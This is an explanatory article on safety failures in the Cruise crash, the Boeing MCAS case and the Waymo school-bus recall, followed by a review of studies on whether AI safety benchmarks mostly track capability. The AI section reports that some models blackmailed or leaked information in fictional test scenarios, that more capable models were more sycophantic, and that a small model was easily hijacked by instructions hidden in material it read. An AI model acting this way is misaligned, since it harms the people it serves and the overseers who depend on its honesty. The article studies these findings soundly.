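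The Cruise had been tracking the woman for half a minute when she entered the crosswalk against the signal, 7.9 seconds before it hit her. It kept accelerating because its software predicted, correctly, that she would leave its lane in time. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise did, at about 22 miles per hour. Within a second, the Cruise was no longer tracking her reliably.

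She entered the Cruise's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, 21.5 feet ahead of it. According to Exponent, the car could have avoided hitting her by braking at that moment. It commanded braking about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. The software classified the collision as a side impact. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped.

About a twentieth of a second later, the car began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, until the software detected that a wheel was slipping and stopped the car. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving.

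Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, but concluded that the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter its lane contributed to the crash. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman goes further, arguing that the car should have needed a person's permission before moving again, because it had just tracked a pedestrian who then disappeared.

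Cruise nevertheless recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and described the behaviour as a defect. The two positions are compatible if "failure" means a departure from the design. The software carried out a response that its designers had provided for side impacts, but it had misclassified the impact. The system therefore only partly did what its designers wanted, because they had also provided for staying put. In ISO 21448's terms, the misclassification was a performance insufficiency, and the lack of any rule about a person who had just disappeared from view looks like an incomplete specification.

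Reaching a minimal risk condition did not ensure that the car would prevent further injury. A developer could test thousands of simulated side impacts, confirm that the car pulled over each time, and never check whether anyone was under it. Cruise has not published the hazard analysis for this feature, so outsiders can't tell whether the company overlooked this risk or judged it too unlikely to matter. Some staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

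Cruise stated that its new software would have kept the car still. In its filing, the company said the problem could arise with a pedestrian low on the ground, but Koopman found that the woman was at least partly on the bonnet before the car ran over her. A fix that works in the original incident may still fail in a slightly different one, as Waymo's recall over school buses also suggests.

### Frequency and hindsight

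Investigators examined these cases because people had died or been severely injured. The cases can show how an assumption in a hazard analysis proves false, but not how often this happens, because investigators don't write reports on assumptions that turned out to be true. To estimate the frequency, researchers would need to take a random sample of assumptions from hazard analyses and compare each with what later happened in use.

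In the filing where it called the crash a "singular incident", Cruise estimated that the same fault would cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 12 million miles a month, as Waymo's has recently, would have such a collision between once a month and once every eight months. By Waymo's figures, human drivers on comparable roads have a crash with a serious or fatal injury about every 4.7 million miles. If every recurrence caused a serious injury, this fault alone would cause between 5 and 47 per cent as many such crashes per mile as human drivers have from all causes. That range is too wide to tell whether the fault added a little or a lot to the risk.

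Hindsight makes the broken links look more obvious than they were. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending judged it to have been more likely than the others did.

Documents written before an accident partly guard against this effect. Boeing's engineer asked about the single sensor almost three years before the Lion Air crash, so at least one person could foresee the danger. But the House staff received about 600,000 pages and naturally quoted the ones that turned out to matter. If engineers raise 1,000 such concerns and their colleagues dismiss them all, rightly in 999 cases, the email about the remaining one will look damning after a crash, even though the usual procedure for handling concerns almost always worked. The ten-second test is stronger evidence because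 it was a measurement that contradicted a stated assumption, and Boeing kept it on file for years.

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the same faulty sensor caused MCAS to activate repeatedly, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off the electric trim. They landed safely, and the captain's maintenance report did not mention that they had done this. If the next flight had not crashed, Boeing could have cited this one as evidence that pilots cope with the failure, although the procedure was designed for a crew of two.

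A fairer way to judge the engineers would be to give independent reviewers the hazard analyses for a dozen aircraft, only some of which later crashed for reasons in those analyses. The reviewers would mark the weakest assumptions without knowing which aircraft had crashed. If they marked the assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS much more often than assumptions that never caused trouble, Boeing should have seen the problem at the time.

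## A recall remedy and the school bus violations that followed

Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses more than 30 times in Austin and Atlanta, apparently without hurting anyone. Unlike the Boeing, Uber and Cruise investigations, this case began with a fault that the company found and corrected before it led to an injury. But the cars kept passing school buses afterward, and Waymo and its critics disagree about whether the correction worked.

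### Two rules for the same bus

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. On an undivided road, drivers in both directions must stop and wait until the signals turn off. The rule protects children who cross in front of the bus, which can hide them from other drivers.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The regulator thought there had probably been similar incidents before, partly because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

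Waymo explained the cause in December, in the filing that became NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, its software could calculate that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on to clear the way, even though the stop arm was still out.

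These features had not caused the problem before. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. The new predictions sometimes led the software to treat a correctly waiting car as an obstruction.

Both rules are reasonable, because a robotaxi that blocks a bus delays everyone on board, and one that doesn't wait for a school bus may hit a child. But a school bus falls under both rules, and they conflict if children are still getting on or off when the software predicts that the bus will pull away. Waiting should then take priority, because an unnecessary wait usually lasts only a minute or two.

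Testing each rule separately could easily have missed the conflict. A car might make way for a city bus in every test, and wait for a school bus in every test where the software expected the bus to stay stopped. To find the fault, engineers needed to test a school bus with its stop arm out that the software expected to move. They also needed to repeat that test after the August release, which changed the software's predictions but, as far as the filing shows, didn't change either rule. In ISO 21448's terms, this looks like an insufficiency of specification, because the design didn't ensure that waiting took priority.

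In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asked whether the behaviour was old or new. If it was new, he argued, Waymo's miles on earlier software had not predicted how safely its cars would behave around school buses. Waymo's filing indicates that this particular fault was new, so the fleet's first 100 million miles, completed in July 2025, could not have revealed it.

The fault may not explain every violation. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, the earliest from 25 September. At least seven of Austin's violations therefore either had another cause or brought no citation that Waymo knew of. The district's transport director also said that some cars had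 not stopped at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. This doesn't fit well with a fault that makes a car slow or stop for the bus and then set off again.

### How Waymo judged the fix

In October, Waymo's engineers found the fault that was causing its cars to pass school buses more often. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a fix without waiting for the next regular update. Waymo told NHTSA that "following successful validation" it installed the new software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over waiting for a school bus, and includes other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses.

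The filing doesn't explain what "successful validation" involved, how many simulated or real encounters it included, or what counted as passing. Engineers could have verified the correction by recreating the known incidents and confirming that the car remained stopped. Validation in the broader sense would have required checking whether the cars now waited for school buses, whatever might cause them to move.

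Waymo finished installing the software before it announced a recall. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had an appropriate fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it. Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall on 2 December, after a review that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The company filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them, so the filing required no further repairs.

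In the filing, Waymo said that no collision had occurred and that the cars' sensors remained fully able to detect people while the cars passed a bus. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company also believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that high safety standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

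Human drivers are a low standard here. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so a fleet could do better than the average driver and still pass many buses illegally. Comparing Waymo with human drivers is more useful for deciding whether to suspend the service. If Waymo's passengers would otherwise travel with drivers who pass school buses more often, a suspension could increase the danger to children. But Waymo's filing gives neither its own violation rate nor the human one, so the public can't check the comparison.

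Austin ISD had asked for a much narrower suspension, covering only the hours when its buses were running, but Waymo refused. Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses, though as far as he knew it had done neither.

### Violations after the fix

In its 20 November letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD complained that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

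These five violations show that Waymo's assurance was premature, if the district described it correctly. They don't show that the fix failed, because Waymo only began installing it on 5 November, and the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, three days before the installation was finished.

Later incidents are more damaging to Waymo's case. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* quotes the district's police chief on a video from 1 December, in which a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, and by early March it had issued 25 tickets, according to The Texas Tribune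 (2026).

#### The remote worker's answer

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these incidents in detail. At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on a road in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

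The Waymo sent a prompt to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for the answer, another car passed the bus. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind followed it, but there was no crash.

Waymo's correction could have worked perfectly and still not prevented this violation. The correction changed how the software weighed waiting against clearing the way, but here the car waited until a person gave it a wrong answer. Koopman says Waymo had two failed fixes, which is fair if the goal was to stop the cars from illegally passing buses. But this incident doesn't show whether the correction removed the fault described in the recall.

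Adding a remote worker helps only if the worker is more reliable than the software in the cases where the software is unsure. NHTSA had already asked Waymo on 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), what criteria the software or remote staff could use to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. One safer rule would let remote staff tell a car to keep waiting, but require a second person to agree before the car passes a bus that may have its signals on. This would sometimes hold up traffic behind a bus that was only parked.

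Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers, which supports Waymo's point that people break this rule too. But the Waymo had stopped correctly, and it might have remained stopped if the worker had answered "Yes".

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January (Education Week, 2026). It later added a 25 March violation, in which a Waymo passed a bus that had stopped for children (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*). The board has not yet announced a probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

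### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In its opening document, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and places "a majority" of those it identified after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Claims Journal reports that the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query replaces the investigation NHTSA opened in October 2025. It could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

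NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix is hard to interpret because its total is confidential. Most of the incidents Austin has made public came before the fix, with 19 by 14 November and about seven afterwards. NHTSA must therefore have counted later incidents that aren't in the district's public total, or left out many of the earlier ones. NHTSA's document lists only eight citations from Austin.

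A majority after the fix also doesn't mean violations became more frequent. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks between mid-September and the completion of the fix, and 30 in the next 35 school weeks. Sixty per cent would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.9. But NHTSA had asked Waymo for incidents going back three years. If the count covers that period, a majority after the fix would look much worse for Waymo.

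Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. If that account is complete, it is strong evidence that something has improved in Austin. The cars committed roughly seven violations in the 15 or so school weeks between the fix and late March. At that rate, they would have committed about nine more in the 20 or so school weeks up to the query, and the chance of none would be about one in 8,000.

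The calculation assumes that the district kept recording violations and issuing tickets in the same way. It also doesn't show whether any improvement came from better software, better remote staff or routes that avoid school buses, although any of these would protect children. A good record since March is weak evidence of whether the November 2025 remedy was adequate, because Waymo may have made further changes in between.

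Citations are much weaker evidence in cities without cameras on their school buses. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Even there, the district learned of the violations only when the Atlanta case prompted it to review its footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo. Koopman notes that the reports from Atlanta depended on someone catching a robotaxi during a violation.

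### Software installed, violations per encounter and children hurt

The first measure, the share of cars with the new software, had reached 100 per cent by 17 November. This figure is useful in an ordinary recall because many owners never bring their cars in. Here it rules out old software as an explanation for the later violations, but it doesn't measure whether the new software made the cars wait.

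To find that out, investigators need the rate of violations:

violations per encounter = illegal passes ÷ encounters with stopped school buses

If Waymo's cars illegally passed 15 buses in 1,500 encounters before the fix and 15 in 15,000 afterwards, the number of violations would be the same but the rate would have fallen by 90 per cent. NHTSA's December request asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. A breakdown of those encounters by software version would show whether the fix lowered the rate. Investigators would still have to examine each remaining violation to find out why it happened.

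The same rate would show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers. Over a school year of about 36 weeks, 7,000 illegal passes is roughly 194 a week. Austin ISD put Waymo's average in the autumn at 1.5 a week, or about one pass in 130. Waymo's cars were about as bad as the average driver if they also made up one in 130 of the vehicles that encountered stopped buses, but if they made up only one in 1,300, they were ten times worse, which is roughly what Koopman estimated.

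The district instead compares how human drivers and Waymo's cars behave after a ticket. Its assistant police chief told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Koopman puts the share of human drivers who reoffend at 2 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because one person encounters far fewer school buses than a whole fleet does. But the cars run the same software, so a ticket for one car alerts the company to a fault that may affect them all.

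A short test can't establish a low violation rate. Suppose the two cars in the parking lot each approached a bus every five minutes for four hours, making 96 approaches in all. A fault that occurred once in 100 encounters would have a 38 per cent chance of not appearing, and one that occurred once in 1,000 would have a 91 per cent chance. A clean result would therefore have been weak evidence that the cars were safe around school buses, though Waymo may only have wanted to collect data that day.

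The violation rate is still a proxy for harm, because it counts a slow pass in the far lane with no child nearby the same as a pass while a student is in the road. Investigators could use the cars' recordings to grade each violation by the car's speed and its distance from the nearest child.

The number of children hurt matters most, but it is too small to show whether the fix worked. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, Waymo's cars would have an even chance of making almost 700 such passes without an injury. After 25 passes with no injuries, the risk could still be as high as about 11 per cent per pass, the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence. An injury would show that the danger was real, but investigators would have to find out whether the recalled fault, a remote worker or something else caused it.

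Waymo's point about its sensors matters here, because a robotaxi that passes a bus while scanning for children is probably less dangerous than a driver who hasn't noticed the bus. But sensors can't reliably detect a child hidden behind the bus, and by the time she steps out it may be too late to stop, as it was when a Waymo hit the girl in Santa Monica.

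## Statistical tests of whether AI safety benchmarks measure capability

When a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) gives someone dangerous advice, often nobody else sees it, whereas a camera can record a vehicle illegally passing a school bus. Developers therefore depend heavily on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that they can run and score before releasing a model. Researchers designed some of these to measure safety. Since 2024, other researchers have checked whether the scores reflect anything more than how capable a model is.

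### From a worry about harm to a published score

BBQ is a widely used benchmark for social bias. One of its questions describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information, and a model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype. A developer runs a new model on the benchmark and publishes the share of correct answers next to its mathematics and coding scores. If the share has gone up, readers are likely to conclude that the new model will treat people more fairly.

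That conclusion could be wrong, because a model that reasons badly might also pick John. Desai, Truong and colleagues make this point in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which looked at 11 model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Only three of the releases reported a bias benchmark. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

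Developers also report how well their models handle harmful requests. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers generally measure safety by how often a model refuses such requests, although recent work also gives credit for helpful answers, such as an explanation of why the model can't comply. The refusal rate is a proxy for harm, since it doesn't measure whether people who got an answer hurt anyone or whether those who were refused found the information elsewhere.

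### Reducing capability to one number

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety scores rise as models become more capable, even without work on safety. If so, a developer could train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the paper's title calls *Safetywashing*. The team, led from the Center for AI Safety, tested 27 base models, which only continue a text, and 26 chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. All of these models are long out of date.

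Each model took 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. Ren and colleagues rescaled every benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted more because of its units. They then used principal component analysis to combine the 12 results:

capability score = w₁ × result 1 + w₂ × result 2 + … + w₁₂ × result 12

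The method chooses the weights, whose squares must add up to 1, so that the score spreads the models out as much as possible. For the chat models, this single score accounted for 71 per cent of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They set up every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

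Here is the calculation for five invented models, with two capability tests instead of 12. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety rules.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.0 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 20 | −1.0 | 42 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 1.0 | 55 | 90 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 0.5 | 58 | 40 |
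| E | 80 | 40 | 1.5 | 71 | 55 |

With only two tests whose scores rise together, both weights are 1/√2. The standard deviation is 14.1 points on each test. Model A is 20 points, or 1.41 standard deviations, below average on both, so its capability score is (−1.41 − 1.41) ÷ √2 = −2.0.

The rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. From weakest to strongest, the capability order is A, B, D, C, E and the truthfulness order is A, B, C, D, E. Only C and D differ, by one rank each, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. The jailbreak resistance order is D, E, B, A, C, so Σd² is 24 and ρ is −0.2. By this method, the truthfulness test looks like another capability test, but the jailbreak test doesn't.

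### Which scores rose with capability

Ren and colleagues needed a standard for what counts as a high correlation. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark. They treated anything below 0.40 as low. These are some of the results for the chat models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
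|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering when the text settles the matter | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
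| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Answering when the text leaves the matter open | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose strongly with capability. TruthfulQA scores also correlated at 0.83 with the computing power used in training, so a developer could expect a better score from a larger model without working on truthfulness. GPQA and QuALITY were included because researchers had used them in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

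The more capable models did worse on the benchmarks at the bottom of the table. They were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they knew more that could help someone build a weapon. The second result, from WMDP, is almost true by definition, because the benchmark counts correct answers about dangerous science against a model.

The tests indicated that the disambiguated half of BBQ measures capability and the ambiguous half does not. BBQ includes the disambiguated questions as a comparison, since answering them takes only ordinary reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on the disambiguated half as a measure of safety.

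They also show how a formula can build capability into a safety score. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it reports 70 per cent confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + (share right × share wrong)

This simple form assumes that a model always reports the same confidence. Suppose one model always reports 95 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time. Its Brier score is 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925. Another always reports 60 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, which is much worse. In the real data, accuracy across language models had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score and 0.20 with a measure based on calibration error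 alone.

The correlations in the middle of the table are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. With 26 models, the usual approximation gives a correlation of 0.33 a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6. The uncertainty is larger than this because several models came from the same families. The strongest correlations, positive and negative, are far enough from zero to remain distinguishable from it despite this uncertainty.

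### What the correlations leave open

TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81 with capability is consistent with two explanations. The test may mostly measure general knowledge and reveal little about how often models mislead people in practice. Or more knowledgeable models may mislead people less because they repeat fewer misconceptions.

Ren and colleagues want safety research to improve models by more than extra data and computing power would have done anyway. This is a good reason not to spend a safety budget on a problem that larger models will solve. But for someone a system might hurt, it makes no difference which team's work prevented the injury. A self-driving car with a better general vision system will usually also be better at detecting pedestrians, so it will hit fewer of them.

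To separate the two explanations, researchers would also need to measure harm. They could take models with about the same capability score and check whether those with higher safety scores hurt fewer people. If so, the safety benchmark would contain information that the capability score lacks. If harm fell as capability rose but the safety score added nothing, the capability score would predict harm just as well. Neither the study by Ren and colleagues nor the later studies discussed below include a count of people harmed, so their data can't be used for this comparison.

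Total harm may also rise even as each answer becomes safer. If the chance of a harmful answer falls from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000 but people ask three times as many questions, the number of harmful answers rises by 50%.

A low correlation is even weaker evidence. A benchmark that scored models at random would have almost no correlation with capability, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The 2026 paper *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* adds a reason for caution.

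That paper reuses the *Safetywashing* data for nine benchmarks that have little or no positive correlation with capability. It finds that most of these benchmarks barely correlate with one another, and only the three jailbreak tests clearly do. Benchmarks can therefore all measure something other than capability without measuring a common quality called safety.

### Newer models and agents

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how much depends on the way a benchmark adds up its results. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email. In one benchmark, R-Judge, the model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The same set of labels gave three different correlations with MMLU, a general knowledge test:

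| Way of scoring R-Judge | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| F1, the benchmark's main score | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy, the average over safe and unsafe records | 0.71 |
| Specificity, the share of safe records labelled safe | 0.16 |

Under Ren and colleagues' rule, specificity would pass as distinct from capability and the other two would not. But a model that labelled every record safe would have a perfect specificity while missing every danger. F1 has the opposite weakness. It combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

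F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a model that labelled every record unsafe would have a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results had a lower F1 than that, although all five distinguished safe from unsafe records to some degree.

AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks. It also had the worst specificity on R-Judge, and attackers could easily hijack it with instructions hidden in the material it read. Its AgentHarm score alone can't show whether it refused the harmful tasks or failed to finish them.

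The choice of models matters as much as the choice of score. In the invented table, the correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance is −0.2 with all five models, but −0.8 without model C. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem in real data. Among their first seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, it was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

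Wang and colleagues gave models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. More capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. The correlation was weaker across 40 models, at −0.16, but the uncertainty is large enough that the underlying relationship may not have changed.

Desai and colleagues ran the broadest follow-up, covering 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They kept the 48 benchmarks that ranked models reliably. Safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often ranked models quite differently. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other kinds of safety, by an average of 0.04. This comparison ignores whether a correlation is positive or negative, so it also counts cases where behaviour got worse as capability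 increased.

The result is clearer for BBQ accuracy, which correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). If BBQ accuracy is a developer's only published measure of bias, a better score may therefore largely reflect better reasoning.

To check whether their results depended on old models, Desai and colleagues split the set of models at October 2024 and repeated nine tests on each half. Eight results held in both halves. The ninth was in the same direction but was too uncertain with half the models. The newer half includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash, which later models have overtaken.

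They also found that how a benchmark is graded can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks graded by another language model ranked models similarly, even when they were meant to measure different things. This may explain part of the 2024 pattern, because most of Ren and colleagues' capability tests have fixed correct answers, as do many of the safety benchmarks that correlated with them. It can't explain the whole pattern, since MT-Bench is graded by language models and still had a correlation of 0.79.

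Other results suggest that some benchmarks measure more than capability. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for two knowledge tests, AgentHarm scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate jailbreak test, though the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence about that behaviour rather than safety in general. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety depending on which company made them.

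Whether safety correlates with capability depends partly on how researchers label each test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measures capability with a public ranking in which users vote for the answer they prefer. Ren and colleagues had classed the same ranking as an alignment benchmark, meaning one for how well models follow people's goals, and found a correlation of 0.62 between it and capability. They also classed GPQA as a safety benchmark, whereas Wang and colleagues treated it as a measure of knowledge.

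### Recommendations and objections

Ren and colleagues recommend that the creators of every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability and design it so that this correlation is low. They also recommend that developers claim progress on safety only if it has improved more than the gain in capability alone would explain. An alternative is to compare safety methods on the same model, which holds capability constant. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep to this convention, because they had already abandoned a similar one for testing image recognition on corrupted pictures.

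The first recommendation is useful and takes little work, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a single figure isn't enough. Benchmark creators should also name the models and the scoring rule, and show how much the figure changes when they leave some models out. Desai and colleagues add that weak correlations between safety benchmarks don't prove that the benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several things. Neither team rejects the finding that many safety scores correlate with capability.

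Designing safety benchmarks to have a low correlation with capability is riskier. It would favour measuring harms that capability doesn't reduce, and could lead developers to stop measuring harms that it does reduce. A car company that dropped its pedestrian-detection test because the results correlated with general vision performance would no longer notice if an update made pedestrian detection alone worse.

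Ren and colleagues go further and say that alignment theory, the largely conceptual study of how to make AI systems pursue the right goals, is counterproductive for guiding safety research on machine learning. Their data support the narrower claim that verbal arguments are a poor way to predict which benchmarks will correlate with capability. They didn't test whether research based on the theory has made any system safer.

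### Right once and right every time

All these correlations use average scores, and Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark. An average can be high even if a model sometimes fails at a task it usually gets right. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for such failures with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

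The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variations, the average fell to 86 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, according to Faisal. The gap was much larger for weaker models. Every model in the main comparison solved at least 98.5 per cent of question families when one success was enough, but the lowest-scoring model was consistent on only 18.6 per cent.

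Random errors could explain much of the fall from 97 to 86 per cent. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time and errs at random will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ = 89 per cent of the time. The figures also overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries.

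If every wrong answer did the same damage on its own, expected harm would depend only on single-try accuracy, but consistency matters when a task needs many correct answers in a row. A warehouse system that reads the hazard labels on 20 containers a day, and gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, will read all 20 correctly on only 54 per cent of days. One mistake may put incompatible chemicals together. A worker who has seen the system read the same kind of label correctly several times may also stop checking, much as test drivers grow less alert when a car rarely fails.

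But a more consistent model isn't always safer. Two models could both be right 97 per cent of the time, with one making random errors and the other always failing on the same 3 per cent of questions. The second will do better when each question has to be answered correctly four times, yet all the harm may fall on one group. An overall score can hide this, just as a crash total can. Repeating questions can reveal it only if some of them involve that group.

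Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' study, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a larger set of visual questions. Accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6 to 27.5 per cent even as overall scores rose, and in an initial comparison of eight models, 16 per cent of the items were not solved by any model in any of three runs. A developer who looked only at the overall score would miss this weakness. To judge whether it is dangerous, the developer would also need to know where the system has to count things and what happens to people when it counts wrong.

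## Reviews of what published AI evaluations leave out

Correlations between safety and capability scores can only cover existing benchmarks. If nobody tests for a kind of harm, it won't appear in any rankings, however many people it hurts. To find such gaps, several teams have read large numbers of published evaluations and counted what they measure.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports the claim people base on it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, explain the idea with GSM8K, a widely used set of mathematics problems. Its creators wanted to measure multi-step reasoning, which nobody can observe directly, so they gave models grade-school word problems and counted the answers that exactly matched the correct one.

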